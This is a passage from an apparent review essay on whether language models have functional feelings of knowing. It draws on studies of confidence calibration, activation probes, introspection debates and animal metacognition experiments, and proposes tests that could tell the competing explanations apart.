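All seven models answered more questions correctly after learning the facts, but six became worse at telling which questions they could answer. Qwen2.5-3B had been fairly good at this and fell almost to the level of guessing. The models erred in both directions. Qwen2.5-7B wrongly said "no" to 39% of the questions it could answer, up from 20%, while Qwen2.5-32B wrongly said "yes" to 73% of those it couldn't, up from 62%.

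These questions were not in the training data, so the results show that training disturbed the models' judgment, not that the models failed to notice particular new facts. Another experiment tested Qwen2.5-7B on the 5,000 questions it had learned. Its accuracy on them rose from 68.0% to 87.4%, but the AUROC of its judgments fell from 0.702 to 0.458. After training, the model said it could answer almost every question, whether learned or new. This was usually true of the learned questions, but its accuracy on new ones had dropped from 67.2% to 54.6%. Because it said "yes" to both kinds, its judgments don't show that it was keeping track of what it had learned.

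Fu and colleagues found the same pattern when they edited 200 facts in a model's weights. Accuracy on those facts rose from 3.5% to 64%, while the AUROC fell from 0.594 to 0.553. The 0.594 is unreliable because the model had answered only seven of the 200 correctly before the edits. On 1,000 unrelated questions, the AUROC fell only from 0.726 to 0.709.

Part of the explanation may be that models store facts and judge their knowledge in different layers. To locate the judgment, Fu and colleagues disrupted the words naming a question's subject, then restored the original activations one layer at a time to see which layers brought back the yes-or-no judgment. In Qwen2.5-7B, restoring layer 20 or 21 of 28 had the largest effect for all six prompt wordings. These layers come well after the ones that earlier work had linked to stored facts. Learning facts also changed the early and middle layers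 most, while training the judgment mainly changed the late ones.

If the layers that produce the judgment stay the same while the facts change, the judgment could easily go out of date. But the late effect occurred mainly at the tokens after the question, just before the model responded, so it could reflect the preparation of any yes-or-no output. Asking the models an unrelated yes-or-no question about the same subject would help show whether the late layers specifically assess knowledge or prepare such outputs in general. Fu and colleagues caution that the location depends on the prompt and the method, and doesn't establish a mechanism like the human one.

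Training the judgment afterwards repaired it in all seven models while keeping most of the gain in accuracy. Fu and colleagues then developed a method that stores the changes for facts and for judgment in separate sets of added weights. They save copies of the model as it learns and train the judgment on each copy, so the correct response to "Can you answer this?" can change from "no" to "yes" for the same question. The model learns to judge by what it currently knows instead of memorising a label for each question.

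When a model learned three batches of facts in succession, the AUROC of a judgment trained only after the first batch fell from 0.798 to 0.754, and the model's rate of wrongly saying "yes" rose from 46% to 75%. Retraining after every batch kept the AUROC near 0.80. Without retraining, the judgment was still far better than guessing, so it followed the model's knowledge to some extent. Retraining did not help two older LLaMA-2 models, whose judgments remained at chance after both kinds of training.

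Reasoning can also update a judgment. On 440 mathematical problems, the trained judgment of Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.60 when the model saw only the question. This rose to 0.66 with the first quarter of its reasoning, 0.74 with three quarters and 0.91 with all of it. The large rise at the end is probably because a complete solution usually contains an answer, which the model can judge instead of predicting whether it will find one. The smaller earlier gains are more like a person's feeling of knowing becoming more accurate as they search for an answer.

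A system might also learn about its own abilities from failure. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a chatbot that was bad at the drawing game Pictionary and did not become less confident after playing it. Oppenheimer, one of the researchers, suggests that such chatbots might do better after thousands or millions of trials. Yax and colleagues trained models on that many questions, and the models learned where they were accurate, but only on questions similar to those they had trained on.

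*The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* compared models that had lost ability in different ways and found that partial or outdated memory led to more overconfidence than complete ignorance did. Models that answered from supplied evidence were also less overconfident. Two models with about the same accuracy could therefore differ greatly in how well their confidence matched it.

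### Whether human feelings meet the same demands

People also feel surer than they should when they know a little, as the Israeli participants did about where Yale is. They can also learn something without feeling that they know it better. In Schwartz and Metcalfe's experiment, generating words improved recall but didn't strengthen the feeling of knowing. If every lag between knowledge and judgment ruled out an epistemic feeling, the human feeling of knowing wouldn't count as one either.

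People don't use one signal for everything either. Steyvers and colleagues cite brain research suggesting that some regions carry confidence about one kind of task, while others carry confidence that applies to several. Yax and colleagues cite a visual perception experiment suggesting that human confidence, too, may track consistency more closely than truth. A model whose confidence is only partly shared across tasks, and which is sure of its consistent errors, may therefore resemble people in both respects.

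Fu and colleagues looked for similar errors in the trained judgment of Qwen2.5-7B. On 1,149 questions, all 16 answers they sampled per question were wrong. The model's estimated probability that it could answer these questions averaged 0.41 where its wrong answers varied most and 0.81 where they were nearly all the same.

They also added short texts to 1,460 questions, leaving out any text that contained the right answer. Unrelated words cut the model's average judgment from 0.60 to 0.18, although its accuracy rose slightly. Related words raised the judgment to 0.67. False sentences about the subject raised it to 0.77, more than true ones did, while accuracy fell from 40.8% to 39.7%.

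This looks much like the effect of familiar words on Reder's participants and of wrong letters on Koriat's students, but different processes may be behind the similar errors. Fu and colleagues state that their training doesn't validate Koriat's account of the human process. They also didn't compare the trained model with the model before training, so they can't tell whether training created this sensitivity to cues or preserved it.

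Learning new facts reduced the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B's judgment about as much as deceptive questions reduced the accuracy of people's feelings in Koriat's study. The model's AUROC fell from 0.739 to 0.519, which corresponds to a drop in gamma correlation from about 0.48 to about 0.04 if ties are rare. But people's feelings remained accurate on the ordinary questions in the same test, while the model's judgment failed on ordinary trivia.

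On Koriat's account, when people learn something new, what comes to mind usually changes, and their feeling of knowing changes with it, without anyone having to grade that feeling. The models in Fu and colleagues' experiments lacked an equally dependable connection between what they had learned and what they judged they could answer, and the researchers had to restore it with graded examples.

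## Whether reports of confidence come from the model's own state

Suppose a user asks a model how sure it is that the village school opened in March 1887, and it answers "about 40%". The figure might reflect what happened as the model processed this question, such as several months being active as candidate answers. It might reflect how hard the question looks, since few people know when a small village school opened. Or the model might have learned in training to give figures like 40% whenever a user presses it about an obscure fact. An actual report could combine all three.

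An outsider can also see that a question looks hard, and can learn a model's habits from a few hundred of its past answers, but will find it harder to learn what happened inside the model on that question. Researchers therefore test for privileged access, meaning information about one's own states that an outside observer could not get equally well. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people notice without watching their own behavior.

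Experiments that change a model's activations don't show whether its confidence reports reflect anything specific to that model. Gemma's confidence ratings changed when researchers swapped the activation after its answer, so the ratings depend on an internal state. But that state might contain only an estimate of how hard the question looks, which another model could compute from the same question.

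### Predicting another model's mistakes

A model with privileged access should predict its own mistakes better than another model can. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested this with two models of similar size, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B. They trained each model to predict whether its own and the other's answers to exam questions were correct. When the models could read the answers, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both sets. The researchers think this is because Qwen knows more about the subjects.

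They then hid the answers, so that the models had to predict success from the question alone. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. But Llama gets about 78% of the questions right, so always predicting success would have worked as well as either model. If neither model learned much about individual questions, the comparison couldn't have revealed any advantage Llama had. However, the researchers found similar results with other models and without training.

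Another of their experiments better shows how much an outsider can predict. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the combined graded answers of eight models. It predicted the mistakes of all eight better than predictors trained on a single model's answers, by an average of 0.041 in AUROC. It also predicted Llama3-70B's mistakes much better than Llama's own confidence did, although Llama had no comparable training. Some of its success came from the wording of the answers, which can show any reader traces of how the model arrived at them.

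*Knowing Without Naming* found that the average failure rate of five other models on a question predicted a model's failures better than any probe of the model's own activations. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations improved predictions of correctness over features of the prompt by at most about three percentage points, which was within the noise.

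Some researchers have tested whether models can predict their own behaviour, which is a broader ability than judging their own correctness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations did so more accurately than a second model trained on the same behaviour. Singh and colleagues point out that a model could do this by working out its response internally and then describing it. It could, for example, find its answer first and then report whether it starts with a vowel. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) made a similar comparison with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, testing predictions of how changes to a prompt would affect their behaviour, and found that neither model had an advantage in predicting itself. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models read a record of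 their own past behaviour and predicted how they would behave. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with their actual behaviour, while those of an outside model with the same record reached 0.28.

### How agreement between models hides private information

These comparisons have a flaw that could hide privileged access. Suppose models A and B answer the same 100 questions, and on 80 of them they are either both right or both wrong. A probe of B's activations that predicted B's success perfectly, using no information about A, would be right about A on those 80 questions and wrong on the other 20. A probe of A's own activations that had real but imperfect information about A might also be right on 80. The tie would make it look as though A's activations contain no private information.

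Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, used this idea to look for private information about correctness. They recorded the activations of Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B at the end of each question, before any answer. For each model, they trained probes to predict whether it would answer correctly, one using its own activations and the others using the activations of outside models.

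On the full sets of questions, outside probes did about as well as a model's own, except that Gemma's own probe had a small advantage on factual questions. But Gemma's activations were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other two models, so they may just contain more information about the questions.

The models agreed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. When the researchers scored the same probes only on the questions where models disagreed, each model's own probe did better on all three factual collections. The paper puts the advantage at about 5%, which is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the model's own probe covers:

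share = (own AUROC − best outside AUROC) / (1 − best outside AUROC)

The gain in AUROC was mostly between 0.015 and 0.034. When the analysis added a larger model as an outside source, Gemma's gain on trivia was 0.034, or 6.8% of the remaining distance to a perfect score. That implies an AUROC of about 0.50 for the outside probe and 0.53 for Gemma's own. So Gemma does have private information, but on these questions it barely improves on guessing. Choosing the best layer instead of averaging over layers raised the gain to 0.081.

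Scoring only the disagreements puts the outside probe at a disadvantage, because anything it has learned about the outside model's own success now makes its predictions worse. But this can happen only if the outside model's activations contain information specific to that model, so the result would still be evidence that models have private information.

In mathematics, a model's own probe had no advantage over outside probes, even where models disagreed, and on one set of school problems the outside probes did better. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that a mathematical problem's difficulty depends on its structure, which is the same for every model, whereas success on a factual question depends on what each model memorised. Consistent with this explanation, the advantage on factual questions was absent in the early layers, appeared about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through, and then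 grew, as it would if it came from each model's attempt to retrieve the fact.

The experiment concerns what researchers can read from activations. A model could have private information about a fact and still base its stated confidence on how obscure the topic sounds.

### Recall and truth

The private information in activations may also be about something other than correctness. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) argues that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, not whether the result is true. For example, models learn a strong association between Barack Obama and Chicago. That association can lead a model to complete both "Barack Obama studied in the city of" and "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", which is right in the first case and wrong in the second. An error about somebody the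 model knows nothing about comes from a different process.

To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the name in each question and measured how much its predictions changed. They classified a wrong answer as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Of 12,293 answers from LLaMA-3-8B, 3,506 were correct, 1,406 were associated errors and 7,381 were unassociated errors.

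The table gives the AUROC for telling each kind of error from correct answers.

| Source of the prediction | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of the last token's activation | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

An outsider who only counted page views could therefore detect unassociated errors nearly as well as the probe. The probe detected associated errors less well, at 0.69, but that result is better evidence of information that popularity doesn't provide. Popularity was a much weaker predictor in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026), where probes separated questions a model reliably got right from questions it never got right with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.95, while popularity alone reached 0.60 at most. That comparison left out the harder cases in between and didn't include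 activations from other models.

Cheang and colleagues also trained LLaMA to decline questions it would get wrong. After training on unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions that produced such errors, but only 28% of those that produced associated errors. Training on associated errors instead raised the second figure only to 33%. The model apparently had little information it could use to recognize these errors.

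This result is a problem for detecting false statements from a model's activations, but it isn't evidence against the model having a functional epistemic feeling. People can also feel sure of something false, such as that Sydney is Australia's capital, so a state that tracked the model's own recall would resemble the human feeling more closely than one that tracked truth.

### Habits of sounding sure

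Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it further to behave as a chatbot. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compared six open models before and after the chatbot training. The researchers showed each model an exam question with each of its four options in turn as the answer, and asked for its confidence as a percentage. The calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged 39 percentage points across the models before chatbot training and 61 afterwards, when the researchers used the chat format. The training had made the models slightly better at answering the questions, so the extra confidence didn't come from a loss of knowledge.

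Labelling an answer as the model's own also raised the model's confidence in it, by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points depending on how the researchers asked. The researchers suggest that a model trusts its own process of generating answers. But they had presented all four options in turn as the model's answer, including those it would never have chosen, so the increase must come from the label. A model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but the average total was 198% to 315% when the options were labelled as the model's, and 135% to 243% when they were labelled as the user's. GPT-5.2, a commercial model, showed a smaller bias in the same direction.

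Models also differ in how readily they report partial knowledge. *Knowing Without Naming* asked fourteen models about answers on the tip of the tongue. Gemma-3-27B reported 4 such cases and Mistral-7B 1,468. The number of answers that models had available but failed to produce varied much less, from 132 to 521. The differences in reports are therefore more likely to reflect how each model talks than what it has in memory.

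Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, found a similar pattern in stated confidence. Six models had to match three short answers to an exam question about happiness to their writers, aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal, and several models took it for an adult's. With no information about where the texts came from, DeepSeek V4 got 23% of its matches right, below the 33% expected from guessing, with an average confidence of 88%. Claude Fable 5 got 94% right, with an average confidence of 67%.

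Across the matching conditions, the models' average confidence ranged from 62% to 88%, while a single model's ratings typically varied by only 5 to 13 points around its average. The correlation between confidence and being right was weakly positive for Claude Fable 5 (0.12), about zero for two models, and negative for the other three, reaching −0.27 for GPT-4o. Ratings therefore varied more with the model than with whether the match was right. However, there were only three texts, so there were few differences between items for confidence to reflect. Lee presents the work as a case study, and it can't show how models' confidence behaves in general.

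A model whose confidence stays in a narrow range will look overconfident when the questions are hard. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that every chat model tested was overconfident on a difficult exam, where the models got between 16% and 29% of the questions right, but results on easier tests were mixed.

### Whether activations contain more than the model says

A model might report its confidence poorly because it has little information about its own correctness, or because it has the information and doesn't report it. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) conclude that the answer is mostly no. For each of 12 models, they took the average difference between activations for correct and incorrect answers to 50 questions, and used the direction of that difference to choose among answer options. If the activations contained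 knowledge that was missing from the model's answers, this method should have chosen the right option more often than the model did. On three collections of knowledge questions, it did worse in all 36 comparisons, by 3.4 to 26.0 percentage points. A more elaborate probe did no better.

TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, was an exception. The direction beat the outputs of 11 models on this dataset, by up to 41.3 points. The direction kept almost all of its accuracy when the researchers used the answer text without the question. So it mostly reflected how true a statement sounds, which a model could judge about anyone's statement.

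Other papers seem to contradict this result. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a probe was better calibrated than the model's stated confidence and better at ranking answers. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports probes with AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was close to chance. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026), a philosophical paper, cites a case in which a probe scored 0.85 and the model's own assessment of its answer scored 0.74.

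The conflict mostly disappears if we separate a model's answers from its statements about them. Armstrong and colleagues compared activations with the answers, while the other papers compared activations with the model's stated confidence in the answers. A model can use nearly all the information it has to choose "Canberra" and still give an uninformative percentage when asked how sure it is. *Distilling Self-Consistency* calls this a readout failure, meaning that the model has the information but doesn't express it in words. Part of the gap may exist simply because the probes were trained on graded answers and the models' reports were not. The probes may also be using public features, so the gap doesn't show that the missing information is private.

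### The dispute over introspection

Even when a report depends on an internal state, researchers disagree about whether it counts as introspection. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a "lightweight" account, in which a model's report about itself is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report.

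They give one example that fails and one that passes. When they asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe how it had done so, it claimed to have read the poem aloud several times. It can't do that, and the description probably came from the way human writers talk about their work. In the other example, they asked Gemini about its temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. Software divides each token's score z by the temperature T before turning the scores into probabilities:

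P(v) = e^(z_v / T) / Σ e^(z_u / T)

where the sum runs over every token u. If three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0, a temperature of 0.5 gives the first a probability of 98%, and a temperature of 1.5 gives it 75%. Higher temperatures therefore produce stranger text.

The model has no direct access to its temperature setting. Comșa and Shanahan asked it to write a sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high". The temperature affected the sentence and the sentence affected the judgment, so the report meets their definition of introspection. They add that a model could similarly estimate its uncertainty by generating several answers in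 its hidden reasoning and checking how much they differ.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. If he reads it and says he has a fever, his report is accurate and his temperature caused it, but he hasn't introspected. They propose that a system introspects only if its way of learning about its internal states is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

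They then repeated the temperature experiment with four models from OpenAI and Google, asking for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (video game creatures). At temperatures from 0 to 2, the models nearly always answered that the temperature was "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one. Their answers followed the sentence's style, which the prompt had largely determined. In a second experiment, models judged the temperature used to generate their own sentences no better than other models did, and none did better than chance.

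These experiments show that Comșa and Shanahan's example is fragile, but they are weaker evidence about uncertainty. Software applies the temperature after the model has computed its scores, so the activations behind a sentence's first token can't carry information about it. But competition between March and April arises inside the model and could affect activations that later tokens attend to. A model might therefore have privileged access to its uncertainty even if it has none to its temperature.

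Song and colleagues' standard for introspection also depends on what outsiders can do. If engineers invented an accurate probe that needed little compute, a model that had met the standard could fail it without having changed. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) avoids this problem by basing its criterion on whether a model's decision and its report about that decision share the same internal computation. This criterion is closer to the role of an epistemic feeling, in which one state affects both what a person does and what they say.

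Zakharova argues that both the lightweight account and the experiments based on it overlook that introspection requires someone who introspects. A fictional character has introspected nothing, because the character doesn't exist, even if their diary reads like a record of an inner life. In a chat, each reply is a separate run of the model, possibly on different machines, and nothing like a person's psychological continuity connects them. On her view, there may therefore be no self for a chatbot's report of uncertainty to be about.

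Zakharova's next argument applies even if a persisting self isn't necessary. She holds that introspection can't mislead someone about whose state it reveals. A woman who infers that she is embarrassed from a flushed face in a shop mirror may be looking at somebody else's face, but if she feels embarrassed, she can't be wrong about whose embarrassment it is. Zakharova argues that models lack this immunity because they judge themselves from text that could equally well be about another system. Comșa and Shanahan partly agree. They accept that any model given another model's conversation will continue it as if it had taken part, so they asked for the sentence and the judgment in a single reply.

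Zakharova's arguments are about self-knowledge, and a functional epistemic feeling requires less. If someone pastes Llama's answer into a conversation with Gemma and labels it as Gemma's, Gemma will be wrong about which model gave the answer, but its confidence could still depend on a state that formed as it processed the text. That state doesn't need a self that lasts across conversations. A feeling of knowing may last only a few seconds, and attention connects the tokens of a single reply for at least that long.

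She also objects that the lightweight account makes introspection too common, because many systems that clearly don't introspect still monitor and regulate themselves. Functional epistemic feelings would be too common for the same reason if they required only control, but they also require integration, which excludes simple regulators such as thermostats.

### Cues from one's own processing

Comșa and Shanahan defend their account partly by appealing to human psychology. On several theories, people learn about their own minds much as they learn about other people's, by interpreting behavior. Research on epistemic feelings supports a version of this defense, since those feelings rest on cues rather than direct access to memory. If inference from cues disqualified a report, it would disqualify most human reports of knowing and not knowing.

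In Koriat's letter experiment, an observer who counted the letters a student wrote down could predict recognition as well as the student could. The student might therefore not count as introspecting under Song and colleagues' standard, because counting letters takes little effort. But the observer had to wait for the student to write them. The letters came from that student's attempt to remember the string, and another student might have recalled different ones. An observer who saw only the string FKDR could have said that such strings are hard to remember, but not how well this student remembered this one.

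So a report can be an inference and still come from the person's own state, if the cues come from her own processing. Human feelings don't meet this condition perfectly either, because some questions are more likely than others to make people feel they know the answer. But the feeling also depends on the person, since Reder's participants were more likely to have it when they had recently seen some of the question's words.

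For language models, the evidence for each half of this condition comes from different experiments. Ashuach and colleagues found weak cues specific to one model's activations, and only on factual questions. The swaps in Gemma showed that stated confidence depends on an activation, but not that it depends on the private part of that activation. Kadavath and colleagues came closest to showing both halves together, since each of the two models they compared had a slightly higher P(IK) on questions that only it got right. But P(IK) is trained on the model's own graded answers, so it may reflect which topics the model does well on, and an outsider could learn that from the same answers.

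## Tests that would tell the two answers apart

Researchers who study animals have had a similar dispute since 1995, when a dolphin learned to skip sounds it found hard to classify. Some think such animals assess their own knowledge or perception, while others think the animals have only learned which stimuli tend to go unrewarded. Researchers can adapt most of the experiments each side has proposed to language models.

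### Animals that decline a test

Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018), in *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, gave six monkeys a memory test. A monkey touched five images one after another, drawn at random from a collection of 6,000. The screen then showed two of the five, and the monkey had to touch the one that had come first. A correct choice earned two food pellets, while a wrong one earned nothing and left the screen blank for a while. On two-thirds of the trials, the monkey could instead touch a thumbs-down symbol, which ended the test and earned one pellet. On the other third, it had to take the test.

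If a monkey has a chance *p* of being right, it earns an average of 2*p* pellets by taking the test. A pure guess therefore earns one pellet on average, the same as declining, but half the time it also leads to the blank screen. So declining makes sense only when the monkey has almost no idea of the answer.

The monkeys were less accurate when the two images had come close together in the list, and they declined these tests more often. They were also more accurate on the tests they chose to take than on the ones they had to take, which would not happen if they declined at random. Nothing on the screen showed how far apart the images had been, so the monkeys couldn't have recognised the hard tests by their appearance.

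The dolphin experiment described in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (Hampton, 2009) lacked this safeguard. The dolphin pressed one paddle for a tone of 2,100 Hz and another for any lower tone, down to 1,200 Hz. A third paddle replaced the trial with an easy one, and the dolphin used it mostly for tones just below 2,100 Hz. Those tones were the hardest to classify, but they also had a recognisable pitch.

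### What else could explain the choices

Suppose that answering a 1,500 Hz tone nearly always brings a reward, and answering a 2,080 Hz tone brings a reward half the time. If pressing the third paddle to decline a trial is worth 0.7 of a reward to the dolphin, it will answer the first tone and decline the second. It can do this using only its history of rewards for each pitch, without assessing its own hearing. Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, argues that simple reinforcement learning explains monkeys' behaviour in such tasks. *Metacognition in animals* describes a model that uses familiar principles of learning and no metacognition, but still meets the usual criteria for metacognition in most of the tasks.

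Hampton discusses two further possibilities. Animals usually respond more slowly when they are wrong, so they could learn to decline whenever they notice themselves hesitating. The responses may also compete, so that an animal with no strong inclination towards either answer is more likely to do something else, such as pressing the third paddle. Offering Gemma an abstain option beside four answers raised the same problem of competition.

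Carruthers's explanation differs because it allows that the animal has a feeling. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) reports Carruthers and Williams's proposal that animals respond to risk, anxiety or curiosity without being aware of their own ignorance.

The dispute is over which signal an animal has learned to respond to, so showing that it learned to decline doesn't settle it. The animal could have learned to decline when its memory is weak, and Hampton sees no reason why a private signal should control behaviour by different rules than a light does. Training may likewise have taught a model to output "I don't know" in response to how a question looks, or to a state that varies with how well its own processing is going.

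### Carrying the controls over to models

Hampton suggests a control that changes the stimuli, so that the dolphin has to distinguish a 3,100 Hz tone from tones between 2,200 and 3,099 Hz. If it had learned a general response to difficulty, it would immediately decline tones near 3,100 Hz, but if it had learned about particular pitches, it would have to learn again which tones to decline.

Researchers could train a model to decline history questions with an arbitrary symbol and then test it on chemistry. A model with a functional epistemic feeling should decline the chemistry questions it would get wrong, whereas a model that has learned what hard questions look like should decline any that resemble them, including some it can answer. In the game where models could delegate questions to a teammate, Ackerman found that nearly 30% of the question features that significantly predicted delegation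 were associated with higher accuracy, which is a sign of the second pattern. Scoring only the questions on which two similar models disagree would make the test stricter, because the surface cues are the same for both models.

Another control is to delay feedback. In *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*, Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2010) gave people and monkeys feedback only after a whole block of trials, and in a different order from the trials, so that neither could link a reward to a particular choice. Both still declined the hardest trials. Le Pelley replied that reinforcement learning could produce this result too.

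Withholding feedback during an experiment is a much weaker control for a language model, because its weights don't change in conversation. Any habit of declining certain questions comes from training, so researchers would have to control the training instead.

A third control makes the animal choose before it sees the test. In Hampton's 2001 experiment, monkeys saw an image, waited, and then chose between a memory test and a guaranteed but less attractive reward. The test images appeared only after the choice, so they couldn't influence it. The monkeys were more accurate on tests they accepted than on tests they had to take, and they declined more often after longer delays. On some trials Hampton gave them no image to remember, and they overwhelmingly declined the test. This control can change the conclusion. Subias and colleagues report that when orangutans and gorillas were offered the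 choice before the test, only one animal in each experiment declined appropriately.

Ackerman's models faced a partial version of this test when they had to output only a decision to answer or delegate. But they had already read the question, so its appearance could still have guided them. Hampton's trials without an image suggest a stricter test. Researchers could invent 1,000 villages and train a model on text that mentions them all equally often but gives the year the school opened for only 500, chosen at random. They would then ask the model to decide, for each village, whether it can give the year. The questions all look alike, so a model that relies on their appearance should decline equally often for both halves. If its decision depends on whether it has learned the fact, it should decline more often for the 500 villages whose dates it never saw.

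Fu and colleagues' experiment on newly learned trivia was a rough version of this test, and Qwen2.5-7B failed it by answering "yes" to nearly everything. However, the model already knew many of the answers that the training had left out. Liu and colleagues describe other experiments in which GPT models largely failed to predict what they would later remember, though newer models may do better.

Poor choices made before a test is shown are weak evidence against a feeling. Subias and colleagues report that monkeys were less accurate when they chose before seeing the test than when they chose while looking at it, apparently because seeing the test gave them another familiarity cue. Similarly, Gemma's confidence on multiple-choice questions arose only as it processed the options, so hiding the options would remove both the competition between them and the confidence.

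Ruling out hesitation as a cue takes a different control in models than in monkeys. Templer and colleagues' monkeys took 1,565 milliseconds on average to decline a test and 1,367 to accept one, but these times did not depend on how far apart the images had been. Hesitation therefore couldn't explain why the monkeys declined tests on images that had come close together. A language model can't hesitate over a single token, because it runs through the same layers for each one. But a reasoning model can use the length of its own reasoning, or the word "Wait" in it, as a cue. Having the model decide whether to decline before it writes any reasoning would remove these cues.

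### Making a question familiar

People feel more sure that they know an answer when they have recently seen some of the question's words. Monkeys have similar illusions. In an experiment that Subias and colleagues describe, image contrast affected monkeys' confidence but not their accuracy.

To try this with a model, researchers could have it sort a list of names alphabetically before each question. For half of the questions, the list would include the names in the question, and for the rest it would contain other names. Sorting a village's name gives the model no information about when its school opened. If the model has a feeling like the human one, it should be more confident on the questions whose names it has sorted and attempt more of them, while its accuracy across all of them stays the same. If its confidence only reflects how its probability is spread over the possible answers, the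 confidence should change only when the spread does.

The result could still be ambiguous, because people who have just been discussing a topic may sound surer about it, and a model could have learned this pattern from their text. Researchers would therefore need to find the internal state that changed and steer it back to its earlier value. If the extra confidence and attempts then disappeared, both would depend on that state and not just on the words in the prompt.

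Fu and colleagues came closest to this test. They added related words, unrelated words or false sentences to trivia questions, which shifted the model's judgment that it could answer. But a false sentence can suggest a wrong answer as well as make the subject familiar. The unrelated words also had a much larger effect than the related ones, which suggests that the model was responding to odd text as well as to familiarity. The researchers measured the model's judgment, but not whether it then attempted more questions.

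If familiarity had no effect, the model could still have a functional epistemic feeling that depends on other cues. Steyvers and Peters note that people judge how far to trust someone's knowledge partly by how long that person takes to respond, and that models probably won't use such cues in the same way. This test is better at showing how closely a model resembles people than whether it has a feeling.

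### Training without talk of confidence

Monkeys are better subjects than language models in one respect. They can't read, so a monkey that declines a test can't be imitating a person who says "I'm not sure". To rule out imitation in a model, researchers could remove examples of people expressing uncertainty or declining to answer from its training text. These would include phrases such as "I think" and "it's on the tip of my tongue", as well as descriptions of quiz contestants passing on questions and experts declining to comment. The later chatbot training also couldn't reward hedging or declining.

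The resulting model would have no words for uncertainty, so researchers would have to test it much as they test monkeys. They could teach it that a neutral symbol earns half a point on arithmetic problems, where a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer none. Choosing the symbol then scores better on average whenever the model's chance of being right is below 50%. Next, they would ask it history questions under the same rules. If training on ordinary text had already produced a state that tracks how well the model's processing is going, the model should quickly start using the symbol on the history questions it would get wrong. If its earlier restraint was only imitation, it would have to learn separately which history questions to avoid.

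Researchers could also test whether the model can report its uncertainty. They could teach it to write "not sure" on a few arithmetic problems, then check whether it uses the phrase appropriately on history questions.

The training penalty that favours entropy neurons applies to text on any subject, which gives some reason to expect a signal to survive. However, researchers found those neurons in models trained on plenty of human hedging.

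Nobody appears to have run this experiment on a large model, and it would be difficult. Words such as "perhaps" and "about" occur throughout ordinary writing, so a thorough filter would also remove a lot of knowledge. To see how much of any effect came from that lost knowledge, researchers would need to train a second model with the same amount of text removed at random. Small models would cost less to train, but they often evaluate their answers poorly even with normal training, so a failure in a small model would be weak evidence. A failure in a large model would be evidence against the idea that the signal develops without human examples. It would not show that ordinary models lack a functional feeling, because a state that a model learned from people could still guide what it does.

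### Disabling one signal

If the same state guides a model's decisions and its reports, removing that state should damage both. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* (Cai, Jin and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar test with two monkeys. The monkeys compared the resolution of pictures, then had to keep a hand on the screen for an unpredictable time to qualify for a reward. The researchers measured a monkey's confidence by how long it was willing to wait.

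On some trials, the experimenters applied a magnetic pulse to part of the monkeys' prefrontal cortex 100 milliseconds after the pictures appeared. The pulse didn't change the monkeys' accuracy, response time or average wait. With a sham pulse, the monkeys waited longer after right answers than after wrong ones, but with the real pulse this difference disappeared. So their confidence had stopped tracking whether they were right, though it hadn't fallen overall. A pulse after the decision had no such effect.

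The location of the intervention also matters. Kwok, Cai and Buckley (2019) report in *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex* that monkeys' introspection about memory depends on that region but not on the orbitofrontal cortex. In a model, the corresponding comparison is to remove a random direction of the same size.

In a model, researchers could find a confidence direction from ratings of geography answers and replace each activation's position along it with the average position. This would remove the differences between questions without making the model more or less confident overall. They would then measure accuracy with no option to abstain, and how well abstention, stated confidence and decisions in a second subject separate right answers from wrong ones. The share of this ability that the model loses is

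L = (AUROC before − AUROC after) / (AUROC before − 0.5)

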